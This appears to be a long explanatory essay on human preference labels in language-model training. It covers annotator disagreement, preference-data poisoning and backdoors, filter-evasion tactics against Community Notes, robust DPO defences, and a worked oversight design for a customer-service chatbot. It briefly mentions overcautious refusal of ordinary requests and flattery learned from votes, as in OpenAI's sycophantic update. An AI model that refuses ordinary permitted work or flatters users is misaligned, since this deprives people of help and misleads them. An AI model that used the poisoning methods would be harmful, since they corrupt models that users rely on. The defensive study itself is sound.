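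Training may not preserve the proportions in the labels, even if the dataset does. If the reference model is equally likely to give either response, the assistant would still follow the majority almost every time at β = 0.1, as in the earlier example of a hundred labellers. At β = 1 it would tell the joke 70 percent of the time, which hardly shows more respect for the thirty labellers who disagreed. A developer who takes the disagreement seriously might instead train the assistant to tell such jokes only when users ask for them.

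### Does a label measure what it should?

Requesters often judge labels by how well annotators agree. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue that this confuses reliability with validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures what it is meant to capture. A kitchen scale that always shows 100 grams too much is reliable but not valid.

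They divide measurement into four stages. To measure helpfulness, a requester first defines it, then turns the definition into a task, such as choosing the more helpful of two answers. Annotators do the task, and the requester checks the results. Agreement between annotators helps with this check, but it cannot show that the definition was sensible or that the task matched it. The detailed guidelines that Röttger and colleagues tested made labels of hateful posts more reliable, but whether the labels also measured hatefulness better depends on how well the guidelines defined it.

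*Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Wu and Aji, which found that people rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. If all the annotators on a project share this tendency, they will agree with each other, and the reward model will learn to score length and polish as helpfulness.

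Harvey and colleagues drew on 132 publications and ten interviews with researchers who had worked on annotation projects to identify five sources of problems with labels: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. A moderator might click the wrong button, or have no rule for posts that quote a slur to criticise it. The post might refer to a video that no longer exists, so nobody could judge it properly. Two moderators might differ on whether a joke is demeaning, or one might recognise an insult because it is aimed at people like her.

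All of these could appear in the data as the same disagreement, but they need different remedies. Asking more people would correct for a misclick and show how widely opinions differ about the joke, but it would not supply the missing rule or bring back the video.

In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir and colleagues make a broader attack on the idea of "ground truth", the supposedly correct labels that developers use to train and test models. They argue that requesters manufacture this truth by choosing whom to recruit, what to ask and how to combine the answers. Some of the research they review found that annotators are much more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group. Other work found that men's judgments of street safety miss the risks women face.

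The street example shows how a dataset can measure something other than what its name suggests. Suppose 80 men and 20 women rate photographs of streets, and a street looks safe to most of the men but not to the women. The majority label is "safe", but it is closer to a measure of how safe the street looks to men. Some aggregation methods also estimate each annotator's reliability from how often they agree with the others, and give less weight to those who rarely do. Such a method would treat the women as faulty instruments, which Munir and colleagues call the "noisy sensor" fallacy.

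They are right that a majority can be consistently wrong about other people's experience, but they go too far when they present disagreement in general as a vital signal. Harvey and colleagues' list includes plain mistakes and unclear instructions, and a question about a drug dose has a correct answer whatever the annotators' backgrounds. Both papers rely mainly on published research, and all ten of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees held research roles in North America, so it is uncertain how often commercial preference data has these problems.

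### Can feedback make a model helpful, honest and harmless?

Many developers ask annotators to judge whether answers are helpful, honest and harmless. Researchers at Anthropic proposed these criteria in 2021, partly because they were "simple and memorable". Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that labels based on them are deeply insufficient for making AI safe or ethical. They do not dispute that training on feedback has improved language models in various ways.

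They object to judging harmlessness by comparison because one answer can be less harmful than another and still be harmful. Annotators also judge text without its context, while many harms depend on how people use a system. A strict diet plan may look harmless to an annotator, who cannot know who will read it, but be dangerous for a reader with an eating disorder.

Honesty is difficult to judge because the annotator sees only what the model writes. A model may produce "I'm not sure" because those words are likely in that context, regardless of how likely its answer is to be wrong. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues say that language models have no capacity for introspection, but their argument requires only the weaker claim that annotators cannot see how confident the model is, and so reward expressions of doubt that merely sound appropriate.

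A helpful adviser sometimes questions a request, but helpfulness is often reduced to doing what the user asks. Helpfulness also conflicts with the other two criteria. A model trained to be very cautious may refuse to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a running program. A model that agrees with a user's mistake may seem helpful while being dishonest. Coyne adds that each of the three criteria combines several qualities. Helpfulness, for example, includes correctness and coherence, and an overall label cannot show which of them the annotator was rewarding.

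The strongest reply is that feedback training was meant to be only one of several layers of protection. The paper that proposed the criteria describes them as at least somewhat subjective, and states that whoever deploys an AI must take responsibility for how alignment is defined and how far it has been achieved. A developer can also filter the training data, test the model before launch and monitor its use.

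The critics already accept much of this. In an earlier version of their paper, *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024), they called RLHF "woefully insufficient" but concluded that technical approaches are one tool among many. The 2025 version warns that RLHF may be counterproductive if developers treat it "as a silver bullet". Some of the researchers they criticise may never have treated it that way. The critics quote them describing RLHF as crucial or direct, which does not imply that it is sufficient.

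The reply depends on the layers failing in different ways. Suppose a developer has three safeguards, and each misses one harmful answer in ten. If their failures are independent, about one harmful answer in a thousand gets past all three. If they miss the same answers, one in ten gets through. In the case of OpenAI's flattering update, two layers shared a weakness because both the training and the A/B test relied on users' votes.

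In 2024, Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also argued, more radically, that people use a general-purpose model in too many situations for anyone to specify safe behaviour in all of them, and that developers should instead build smaller models for limited purposes. A company cannot answer this just by pointing to its tests and filters, because those also require someone to decide in advance what counts as unsafe. But the proposal would give up much of what makes these models useful, and the case for it rests on argument rather than on a comparison of how much harm the two kinds of model do.

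## Can hostile labels be filtered out without silencing dissenters?

Hostile labels can be filtered out without silencing dissenters only to some extent. Most filters flag people whose labels contradict everyone else's. Careless annotators produce such labels, but so do honest members of a small community, and a careful attacker produces very few. Other defences limit how much any one person controls, which avoids judging who is honest but makes labelling slower or more expensive.

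### Several labels for each item

The simplest defence is to ask several people to judge each pair of answers and use the majority's choice. Suppose 5 percent of accounts are hostile and the requester assigns three accounts at random to each pair. If honest annotators all agree on the better answer, attackers can win the vote only when they hold at least two of the three places, which happens for about 0.7 percent of pairs.

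The protection is much weaker where honest people disagree. If each honest annotator picks the better answer three times out of four, two of them will split on 37.5 percent of pairs, and a hostile third annotator will decide those pairs. Four honest annotators will split evenly on 21 percent of pairs, which a hostile fifth will decide.

With three labels per pair, the requester pays three times as much or covers a third as many pairs for the same money. Voting also removes honest minority labels along with the attacker's. It does not work for labels from end users, because normally only one person sees each answer.

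### Agreement filters and reputation

A requester can also judge the labellers by checking how often each one agrees with the others. Suppose ten labellers each label the same number of items. Seven always agree with each other. Two come from a minority community and differ from the majority on 40 percent of items, perhaps because the task is to decide which jokes are offensive. The tenth is an attacker who flips 5 percent of his labels and otherwise follows the majority. The requester keeps everyone who agrees with the majority at least 75 percent of the time.

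| Annotators | Agreement with the majority | Result | Labels that differ from the majority's, as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven others | 100% | Kept | 0% |
| Two from the minority | 60% | Removed | 8% |
| One attacker | 95% | Kept | 0.5% |

The filter removes all the honest disagreement and none of the hostile labels. The attacker's 0.5 percent share would have been enough to corrupt the reward model in Rando and Tramèr's experiments, but their backdoor needed about ten times that to persist through PPO.

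The filter limits the attacker to flipping a quarter of his labels, or 2.5 percent of the total, because flipping more would put him below the threshold. If the requester lowers the threshold to 55 percent to keep the two minority annotators, the attacker can flip 45 percent of his labels, or 4.5 percent of the total, which is nearly twice as many.

The choice is harder with real preference data. Anthropic's annotators agreed with its researchers only about 63 percent of the time, so requiring 75 percent agreement would probably have removed most of the annotators.

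A reputation system gives unreliable labellers less weight instead of removing them. The classic version is the Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979. It takes items that several people have labelled, starts from the majority's answer to each, and estimates how often each person agrees with it. It then recalculates the answers with more weight on the reliable people, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

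With two possible labels, someone who is right with probability *p* gets a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If the agreement rates in the table were used for *p*, the attacker's weight would be 2.9 and each minority annotator's 0.4, so the attacker's vote would count about seven times as much as a dissenter's. The model handles an attacker who always lies much better, because it gives that person a negative weight and treats each label as evidence for the opposite answer. It also assumes that people make mistakes independently, so attackers who coordinate can raise each other's scores.

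Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested an agreement filter against simulated attackers. On Community Notes, users of the social network X propose corrections, called notes, to misleading posts, and other users rate them. Its agreement filter removes raters who often disagree with the system's final decisions. The researchers ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. The attackers rated unhelpful notes honestly but gave helpful ones low ratings.

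In the simulation, when fewer than 10 percent of raters were bad, the filter either removed them or missed too few to matter. When about 12 percent were bad and consistently rated helpful notes down, they shifted the consensus so far that the filter no longer removed them, even though they did not coordinate. Only unhelpful notes then appeared. The exact percentage depends on the simulation's assumptions, but any filter that measures people against a consensus can fail in this way once attackers influence the consensus.

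### Limiting what one person controls

After the attacks on Gmail, Bursztein recommended limiting how many labels each account can contribute, a rule that doesn't depend on whose judgment is right. If Anthropic had allowed each person at most 1 percent of the data, no single annotator could have reached the poisoned shares that changed models' behaviour in most of the experiments. But Anthropic would then have needed at least a hundred annotators, and about twenty had produced most of its early data. A limit per account also doesn't stop one person from contributing more labels through several accounts.

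Rando and Tramèr suggest in a footnote that one annotator could write the prompt and another rank the answers. Their attack needs the same prompt to contain a trigger and receive a false label. If 5 percent of annotators are hostile and the requester pairs writers and rankers at random, only 0.25 percent of prompts get both a hostile writer and a hostile ranker. Another 4.75 percent contain the trigger but get honest labels, which train the reward model to ignore it. To poison 5 percent of the comparisons, the attackers would need about 22 percent of the accounts.

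Rando and Tramèr did not test having one person write the prompt and another label the answers. They note that Bai and colleagues had not explored it either, because they got good results with one annotator per prompt. Separating the roles would not stop attacks that require only false labels, such as always choosing the longer answer. It would also exclude the prompt's writer, who may be the best judge of the answers. Someone who asks for help with a rental contract knows which answer solved the problem, and a member of a minority who writes a prompt about a slur aimed at her community may know better than a stranger which answer handled it well.

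### Separate data for two stages of training

Developers often use the same preference data twice. The preferred answers are used for supervised fine-tuning, and the pairs train the reward model. An attacker who poisons this dataset can therefore train the assistant to produce the planted text and the reward model to score it highly. Baumgärtner and colleagues propose using different sources for the two stages, or at least a trusted source for the reward model. They think this is more promising than searching for poisoned pairs, because their own planted answers closely resembled the originals in wording and meaning.

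Baumgärtner and colleagues tested the idea by using a clean reward model to select among the answers of poisoned assistants. Early in training, it selected few answers with the planted mentions, even though the poisoned reward model scored such answers higher. It started selecting them only when most of the assistant's answers contained one. This supports the defence but doesn't fully test it, because they did not retrain an assistant on the clean model's selections. They also simulated the clean reward model, and a second source is useful only if the attacker hasn't reached it too.

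In the PPO experiments of Sanderson and colleagues, poisoning either stage alone failed, which is further evidence for separation. Separation protects much less with DPO, where poisoned preference pairs were enough by themselves. Its main drawback is that the requester has to collect or buy more data, but nobody loses influence for disagreeing.

### Training methods that tolerate false labels

A developer can also change the training method so that a limited number of false labels does limited damage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents what the three researchers believe are the first DPO methods designed to resist an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. They had earlier calculated how many flips such an attacker needs.

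The defence relies on the same simplified model with fixed features, in which flipping a label changes the training push by an amount that depends only on how much the two answers' features differ. The developer can therefore calculate, before training, how much damage each label could do if it were false. A method called Trim-K deletes the K pairs that could do the most damage, whether or not their labels are false, where K is the largest number of flips the developer expects. Soft-Trim-K keeps these pairs but gives them less weight, with the largest reductions for the pairs that could do the most damage.

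Yang and colleagues prove that, whichever labels the attacker flips, Trim-K's average training push differs from that of ordinary DPO on clean data by at most

bias from deleting pairs + K × *δ* / (*N* − K)

where *N* is the number of pairs and *δ* is the potential damage of the most dangerous pair that remains. This also limits how far the attacked model can end up from the clean one, however long training lasts, though the limit may be loose. The guarantee fails if the attacker flips more than K labels. It also assumes that training stays within a bounded region, and it does not carry over directly to a full language model, where each label's potential for damage changes during training.

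For the main experiments, the researchers trained a simple scoring model with 384 fixed features on 160,000 preference pairs from Reddit. They flipped 30 percent of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test and not an estimate of real attacks. The attacker chose which labels to flip at random, by their potential for damage, or to push the model towards a particular target. The table shows how far each trained model was from one trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels, measured as a Kullback-Leibler divergence, where lower is better.

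| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Most damaging pairs | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Ordinary DPO with an extra penalty for drift | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with the same penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| NR-DPO, which corrects for random errors | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
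| DR-DPO, which gives less weight to labels that fit the model poorly | About 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| KLDPO, which gives more weight to labels that fit the model poorly | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |
| WDPO, which guards against shifts in the data | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs it deletes. Against the targeted attack, it was worse than no defence. It deleted only 42 percent of the flipped pairs and also threw out many honest labels. Adding the drift penalty to Trim-K reduced the distance to 0.118, but the penalty alone reduced it to 0.130.

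NR-DPO was by far the best method against random flips, but the targeted attack moved it more than three times as far as it moved ordinary DPO. A developer who had tested NR-DPO only on honest mistakes would have greatly overestimated its safety.

DR-DPO gives less weight to labels that contradict what the model has learned, which would include many honest labels from a minority. Once an attack has influenced the model, honest labels from the majority may contradict it too. KLDPO gives more weight to labels that contradict the model, because its designers wanted a model that would still work if the mix of preferences changed. It resisted the targeted attack much better, so a method does not have to suppress unusual labels to be robust. But its distance from the clean model was already 0.089 without any attack, and the result comes from one attack on one simple model.

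The defences seem less useful against smaller attacks. In tests on three datasets with 5 percent of labels flipped, Trim-K with the penalty left the model at least twice as far from the clean model as ordinary DPO did. It did better than ordinary DPO on all three datasets only when the attacker flipped 20 or 30 percent. A developer also has to guess K. When Yang and colleagues set K to 30 percent on clean data, Trim-K moved the model by 0.018 for no benefit.

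All these figures measure how well a method recovers what ordinary DPO would have learned from the clean labels. A method with a perfect score would therefore still miss any minority preferences that ordinary DPO would have missed.

### Is disagreement a fault or information?

Filters based on agreement treat deviation as a fault, while Munir and colleagues treat it as evidence that people's experiences differ. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on reward models, raises a similar concern that recent filters for preference data (COBRA, fDPO and InfoRM) typically rely on overall statistics and so may miss subtle but valuable labels.

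*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) offers a partial answer. It distinguishes noise caused by problems such as inattention or unclear instructions from disagreement inherent in the task, and places tasks on a spectrum of subjectivity. A requester could then require agreement about a drug dose but preserve disagreement about a joke. This helps with careless work, but someone who wants to change a chatbot's answers on a political question would be working where the requester tolerates the most disagreement.

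Someone paid to damage a company's reputation and a former employee with real complaints may submit identical labels, since both would mark down answers that praise the company. The labels do not record their motives, so any attempt to filter out hostile labels without silencing dissenters has to use other information.

### Looking for disagreement that people share

Checking whether dissenters agree with each other can help distinguish a shared view from careless clicking. If the two minority annotators in the example share a view, they differ from the majority on the same 40 percent of items and always agree with each other. If each instead differed on a random 40 percent because they were clicking carelessly, they would agree with each other only 52 percent of the time (assuming two possible labels). A filter could use this difference to keep annotators who share a view and remove careless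 ones.

In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) developed a statistical model that uses annotators' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while preserving systematic disagreement between groups. On synthetic data with such disagreement, the model recovered the correct labels better than traditional aggregation. They also examined how group size, the rate of disagreement between groups and the amount of spam affected the results.

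Spam is easier to recognise than a planned attack, because colluding attackers agree with each other, as honest dissenters do. Small groups are especially easy to infiltrate. An attacker who falsely claimed the same background as the two minority annotators would supply a third of that group's labels. But an honest dissenter who is the only member of a group has nobody to confirm that the disagreement is systematic.

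### Rewarding agreement between opponents

Community Notes takes a different approach, called bridging. It shows a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out the core formula, which X and Meta both use:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

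A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The algorithm chooses values for the terms on the right of the equation so that its predictions match the real ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty for large values. It infers viewpoints from the pattern of ratings, so raters don't have to declare their politics. X normally shows a note only if its helpfulness exceeds 0.40.

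Suppose 90 raters from one camp call a note helpful and 10 from the opposite camp call it unhelpful. The average rating is 0.9. The bridging formula attributes the split to viewpoint, so it predicts that someone halfway between the camps would give the note about 0.5. If 45 out of 50 people in each camp had approved, the prediction would be 0.9. The note's helpfulness score is the predicted rating from this halfway rater minus the overall average and the rater's leniency.

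A requester could combine preference labels in the same way. A large majority could then no longer decide alone, but the minority could not get its view adopted either. In the example of ten annotators, items that divide the two groups would get no agreed label. X's version also places everyone on a single line of viewpoints. If the main divide is political, people who disagree with the majority because of a disability may not count as a separate group.

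Requiring agreement between camps also keeps many good notes from appearing. In the large simulations of Truong and colleagues, more than 40 percent of helpful notes went unpublished even when every rater was honest. The figure was only 1.3 percent in a smaller test where everyone rated every note, so a shortage of ratings probably explains much of the loss. On X, 88 percent of 1.85 million notes still needed more ratings in January 2025.

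Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, tested whether attackers could fake agreement between opposing camps. Their simulated attackers first rated existing notes as people with different viewpoints would, using a small model that predicted each note's helpfulness and viewpoint from its text. After 100 accounts had each rated 100 notes, the algorithm placed the accounts across most of the range of viewpoints. If accounts like these all rate one note as helpful, the algorithm counts it as agreement between opponents.

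The researchers then used real ratings from X to calculate how many ratings an attacker would need. For up to 10.7 percent of notes with at least ten ratings and a score below the median, fewer than ten well-chosen ratings would have raised the score above the threshold. Sometimes a "not helpful" rating raised a note's score. This can happen because a rejection from someone at the far end of one camp makes the note's viewpoint look like the cause of its poor ratings, which raises the predicted rating from people in the middle.

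These results apply only to the core formula. X's full system also looks for groups of accounts that rate together and delays some notes to collect more ratings. Selvam and colleagues report that X has since added defences against this attack. X publishes its code and, after 48 hours, its ratings, which allowed the researchers to find the weakness but would also help an attacker.

### Comparing people with their own record

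A requester can also check whether a person's labels fit their own history. The minority annotators in the example would pass, because their past labels predict that they will differ from the majority on certain jokes. Suppose the attacker has labelled 1,000 items, following the majority on 950 and falsely favouring one company's product on the other 50. Those 50 labels stand out from the rest.

But a nurse who usually agrees with everyone and then rejects a series of answers about medication would look the same. Reviewers would therefore need to check flagged labels, preferably by asking the labeller for a reason as well. The method also needs a long record for each labeller, which end users who vote a few times a year do not have.

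A simpler check, which Miceli and Posada found on labelling platforms, is to repeat items. This catches people who click at random, but an attacker can easily give the same false label twice. The poisoning experiments on language models provide little evidence about filters based on a person's record, because most altered labels in an existing dataset without giving the attacker a history. The attack on Community Notes is a reason for caution about such filters, because it began by building up a convincing record.

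### One person, one pseudonym

Most of these defences work better if an attacker cannot open dozens of accounts. An outside body could check that each labeller is a real person who has not already registered, then issue them a permanent pseudonym. The requester would see the person's record but not their name. Dissenters could then give unpopular answers without an employer or government finding out, although the requester could still ban the pseudonym.

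Requiring proof of identity to get a pseudonym would exclude people who cannot provide it, possibly including some of the refugees and migrants who do annotation work. The body that issues the pseudonyms would also hold a list of names that a hacker could steal or a court could demand. An attacker could still pay real people to vote.

Experiments on a fixed dataset can't show how well such a scheme would work, because the experimenters assume in advance how many labels the attacker controls. A useful test would measure how much an attacker has to pay for each additional verified account and how many honest people refuse to register.

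## How should a system that learns from human labels be designed?

Suppose a phone company runs a customer-service chatbot that explains bills, changes contracts and issues refunds. It handles 200,000 conversations a month. Customers vote on 4,000 of them, giving 2,800 a thumbs-up and 1,200 a thumbs-down. Six annotators each compare 500 pairs of answers, and every month the company trains a new version. All three critiques apply to this fictional company. Customers could vote in bad faith, the company decides what counts as a good answer, and it could promise "a human in the loop" on its website without explaining what that human does.

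Labels can only improve later versions of the assistant, so they cannot help the customer who is chatting now. The company should therefore first require an employee to approve any refund above, say, 50 euros before the assistant issues it. This slows refunds and means paying another salary. The company should also keep these approvals out of the training data unless the employee has given a reason, because a decision that is right for one customer can still be a bad example for the model to learn from.

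### Should votes train the model?

Customer votes should probably not be used directly to train a company's assistant, because customers tend to vote on whether they liked the outcome. Suppose the contract imposes a fee of 90 euros for leaving early. Of 100 customers who vote after the assistant correctly tells them this, 70 vote the answer down. If the assistant wrongly promised to waive the fee, 90 out of 100 would vote it up. Training on these votes would teach the assistant to make promises the company won't keep. This can happen without an attacker, and OpenAI suspected the same mechanism when one of its updates made its model flatter users.

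An attacker could do more damage on rare questions. If only 30 customers a month vote on answers about a discontinued tariff, someone with 60 accounts can outvote them two to one, even though those votes are only about 1.5 percent of the month's total.

Using votes to choose which conversations annotators study is safer than training on the votes directly. A thumbs-down then sends the answer to an annotator who can check it against the contract, and only the annotator's verdict is used in training. An attacker can still waste the annotators' time. If they can study 400 of the 1,200 downvoted conversations and an attacker adds 1,200 false votes, a random selection of 400 will contain only about 200 real complaints. Limiting the votes per account would help. The annotators should also read some conversations without votes, because a customer who received a pleasant but wrong answer has no reason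 to complain. If 2 percent of the answers without votes contain a serious error, a random sample of 100 has an 87 percent chance of including at least one.

This design answers the security critique but strengthens the critique about organisational power. Thousands of customers lose their direct influence on the model, and six annotators paid by the company now decide which complaints are justified. The company could partly make up for this by publishing how often the annotators uphold complaints on each topic. Customers and journalists could then question, for example, a 95 percent rejection rate for complaints about cancellation fees.

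It also creates a different security problem. Each annotator supplies a sixth of the comparisons, or about 17 percent, and in most of the experiments an attack succeeded with a much smaller poisoned share. The company could have two people independently judge the pairs that involve money. If these make up a quarter of all pairs, the team can cover 2,400 pairs a month instead of 3,000.

### Who should judge what?

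The six annotators are not the right people to judge everything. Coyne advises collecting separate labels for each kind of question, which the phone company could do as follows.

| Question about an answer | Who judges | What their judgment contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Is the cancellation fee correct? | Billing staff who can see the contract | Evidence about a fact |
| Is the tone too chatty? | Annotators who apply the company's style guide | An extension of the designers' judgment |
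| Would customers find this reply to a bereaved person insensitive? | A representative sample of customers | Evidence about customers' views |
| May the assistant offer discounts before it explains how to cancel? | A randomly selected customer panel whose decision the company has agreed to accept | Authority |

The company can settle questions of style itself, but it has a financial interest in the question about discounts. Customers might also reasonably disagree about discounts, since some would welcome an offer and others would feel trapped. A panel would address the critique about organisational power only if the company accepted decisions that cost it money, and many companies would not.

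A representative panel can also miss harms that affect few people. If 2 percent of customers are blind, a random panel of 50 has a 36 percent chance of including none of them, and nobody may notice that the assistant keeps sending bills as pictures. Coyne distinguishes representation, which suits learning what a community thinks, from diversity, which suits finding harms. The company should therefore recruit some blind testers separately and not treat their reports as votes that a majority can overrule.

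This design makes more work for annotators, who used to choose the better answer and now have to answer several questions about it. Coyne acknowledges that separate pipelines also require more computing power. He cites research in which labels for separate aspects worked better than overall ones, so better quality may make up for some of the company's extra expense.

If the company adds up the scores for the separate qualities, a very friendly answer with the wrong fee could score higher than a curt answer with the right one. It would be simpler to reject every answer with a wrong fee and use the other scores only to rank the rest.

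### Who writes the instructions, and who can object?

Suppose the instructions tell annotators to prefer answers that mention the company's current offer. An annotator has to apply this rule to answers for a customer who is closing her late husband's account. The annotator thinks the rule is wrong, but she must follow it or risk a low score.

To avoid this, the company could draft the instructions with the annotators and add a button labelled "this rule does not fit". Someone outside the product team, perhaps the head of complaints, would reply in writing within a week. Until then, the disputed label would not be used for training or count towards the annotator's score. The company should publish the instructions so that customers can object to them too.

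This procedure answers the critique about organisational power, but changing a rule makes old labels inconsistent with new ones. After four months the company has 12,000 comparisons. If the change affects 5 percent of them, someone has to judge 600 pairs again, which is more than a month's work for one annotator. A dishonest annotator could also file objections to keep inconvenient labels out of training. And in a team of six, a manager can usually guess who objected, so the procedure protects annotators only if their contracts also protect them.

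### What should the company record about each label?

For every label, the company should record a pseudonym for the labeller, the date, the version of the instructions and the version of the model that wrote the answers. It should also record how the conversation was selected, whether the labeller saw a suggestion from a model, and which training runs used the label.

With these records, the company can undo an attack. Suppose it discovers in September that one annotator has submitted false labels since June. If it trains each version from the same starting model on all the labels so far, it can delete that person's labels and train once more. If each version builds on the previous month's, the company has to go back to the May version and repeat every update since then. Honest labels from those months are still usable, although some compare answers that a corrupted model wrote.

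The records also help with the other two critiques. Suppose annotators accept 90 percent of a model's labels when they see its suggestions, but annotators working unaided choose the same labels only 60 percent of the time. The company then knows that much of its "human" feedback comes from the model. It can also use the records to tell customers accurately whose judgment the assistant reflects.

The main drawback is surveillance, because a company that can use a file to identify an attacker can also use it to identify an annotator who keeps disagreeing with management. The company could have a separate department hold the list of names and release one only after evidence of abuse, but in a small firm the two may have little separation in practice.

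### Which tests should a new version have to pass?

The company needs test questions whose answers come from its contracts, not from its annotators. Otherwise, annotators who tend to accept the assistant's mistakes would also raise its test score. Some questions should come from customers who insist on something false, such as that a fee does not apply to them, to test whether the assistant gives in.

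A small test set often can't show whether an update has made a model worse. Suppose the old version gets 20 of 500 questions wrong and the new one gets 30 wrong. If two equally accurate versions each answered a different set of 500 questions, their error counts would still differ by 10 or more about one time in six. The company should therefore give both versions the same questions and read every answer that changed.

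Rare topics need their own tests, because an attack on one of them, such as a discontinued tariff, would hardly affect the overall score. But more tests produce more false alarms. With 20 topics and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm on each, a good version would fail at least one test in 64 percent of months. A stricter threshold for raising an alarm would reduce false alarms but let more real faults through.

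The company can also train a second candidate without the month's new labels. If only the candidate trained with those labels outputs a promise to waive fees, the labels are the likely cause. This test roughly doubles the cost of training, so the company might run it only when an answer has changed suspiciously.

The tests must cover the finished model, because Sanderson and colleagues found that attacks on two stages of training can succeed together even if each looks harmless alone. A company that bought its fine-tuning examples from one supplier and its comparisons from another could approve both after separate checks and still release a corrupted assistant. Even a test of the finished model can miss a backdoor, so the system should also limit the damage a bad version can do after release.

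### Releasing a version in stages

The new version could first answer copies of real questions without any customer seeing the answers. The company would then give it 1 percent of conversations, later 10 percent, and finally all of them.

Each stage has to be long enough to reveal a problem. At 1 percent, the assistant handles about 200 conversations in three days. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one occurs in that time. A week at 10 percent gives about 4,700 conversations and probably four or five such answers, but someone still has to notice them. Annotators should check a random sample at each stage, because customer votes could make a flattering version look like an improvement.

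The company should decide in advance which results will make it withdraw a version, and give one named person the authority to withdraw it without a meeting. This makes the claim of human oversight concrete, because customers can learn who can stop the assistant and under what conditions. The company must keep the previous version ready for use, which costs money, and returning to it brings back its old mistakes.

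Customers may still rely on what a version told them after the company withdraws it. If the assistant wrongly told 40 people that they could leave without paying, the company needs to find those conversations and either keep the promises or contact the customers. It should also mark the labels from that period, since votes for the false promises could otherwise enter a later training run.

### Could the company do without human labels?

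Automated checks could replace many human labels. A program can compare the fee in an answer with the fee in the phone company's billing database, and a language model can judge the tone. Rule-based checks use no labels, so hostile labellers can't corrupt them. Sanderson and colleagues mention one remaining attack, on decentralised training in which untrusted computers generated the answers. The phone company can avoid this by generating all the answers itself. But poisoned examples could still enter through supervised fine-tuning, and they did not test whether training on automated checks would remove the effect of those examples.

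The change also gives more power to whoever writes the program that checks answers. A program that rewards every answer with the correct cancellation fee would give full marks to one that leaves out the customer's right to cancel for free within the first 14 days. If the billing database contains a wrong fee, training will reward that error every time, with no annotator to question it. An attacker who can edit the database or the program would have more influence than one with hundreds of voting accounts.

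AI feedback has a similar effect. Coyne explains that in Constitutional AI, the designers choose principles that are usually more specific than a typical annotator instruction such as "avoid harmfulness", and so contain more of the designers' own preferences. The judging model then interprets each principle using what it learned from its training text. If a manager at the phone company adds the principle "prefer answers that keep the customer", it could influence hundreds of thousands of comparisons a month. An annotator given the same instruction might object, but the judging model would normally apply it.

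Coyne describes a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside body, chosen for example because it is representative, selects the principles. The model then extends that body's judgment instead of the designers'. This answers the critique about power better, although a company that organises the consultation can still influence who takes part and what they discuss. In another variant, Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model extracts the principles from people's existing labels. False labels would presumably influence the model again, but a person reading the principles might notice a strange one.

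Written principles have an advantage over thousands of separate labels because the company can publish them and customers can argue about them. The phone company could reasonably use a program to check fees and a language model to judge routine questions of tone. People would still judge replies to bereaved customers and cases where the program and the language model disagree. Two people should have to approve any change to the principles or the program.

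The company would also need some human labels to check the judging model. With 300 a month, it could estimate an agreement rate of 80 percent to within about 4.5 percentage points. If those labels were split evenly among 20 topics, each topic would have only 15 and the margin would be about 20 points, so serious bias on one topic could go unnoticed for months.

### Laws and standards

The European Union's AI Act contains the most relevant binding rules, but most of them apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as AI that employers use to choose between job applicants. The phone company's assistant would not normally count as high-risk, though a system that assessed customers' creditworthiness would.

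| Rule | What it requires or recommends | Whom it binds | Does it address annotators' standing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee, override and stop the system while it is in use | Providers of high-risk systems | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Protection against harmful feedback loops and data poisoning | Providers of high-risk systems | No |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Sound management of training data, including its origin and labelling | Providers of high-risk systems | Only labelling as a process |
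| AI Act, Annex III, point 4 | Treats certain AI for managing workers as high-risk | Providers and users of that software | Indirectly, as workers |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Describes attacks on machine learning and possible defences | Nobody, as it is voluntary | No |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | A plan for future updates to a medical device | Manufacturers whose plan the FDA has authorised | No |

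The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the oversight rule as of July 2026. People who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and reject its output, and stop it. The rule covers the review of a system's decisions and does not mention people who label training data. It also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that this focus on providers neglects how design and working conditions cause the bias. An employee who has ten seconds to review each refund will probably approve most of them, even if she understands automation bias well.

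Article 15 addresses the learning loop more directly. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers of high-risk systems that keep learning must reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This requirement fits the hospital model whose false prediction becomes a training label. Providers must also take measures against data poisoning "where appropriate". The article covers attacks by "unauthorised third parties", a phrase that fits a hacker better than an annotator whom the company has authorised to label. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in this article and in the corresponding rules for general-purpose models.

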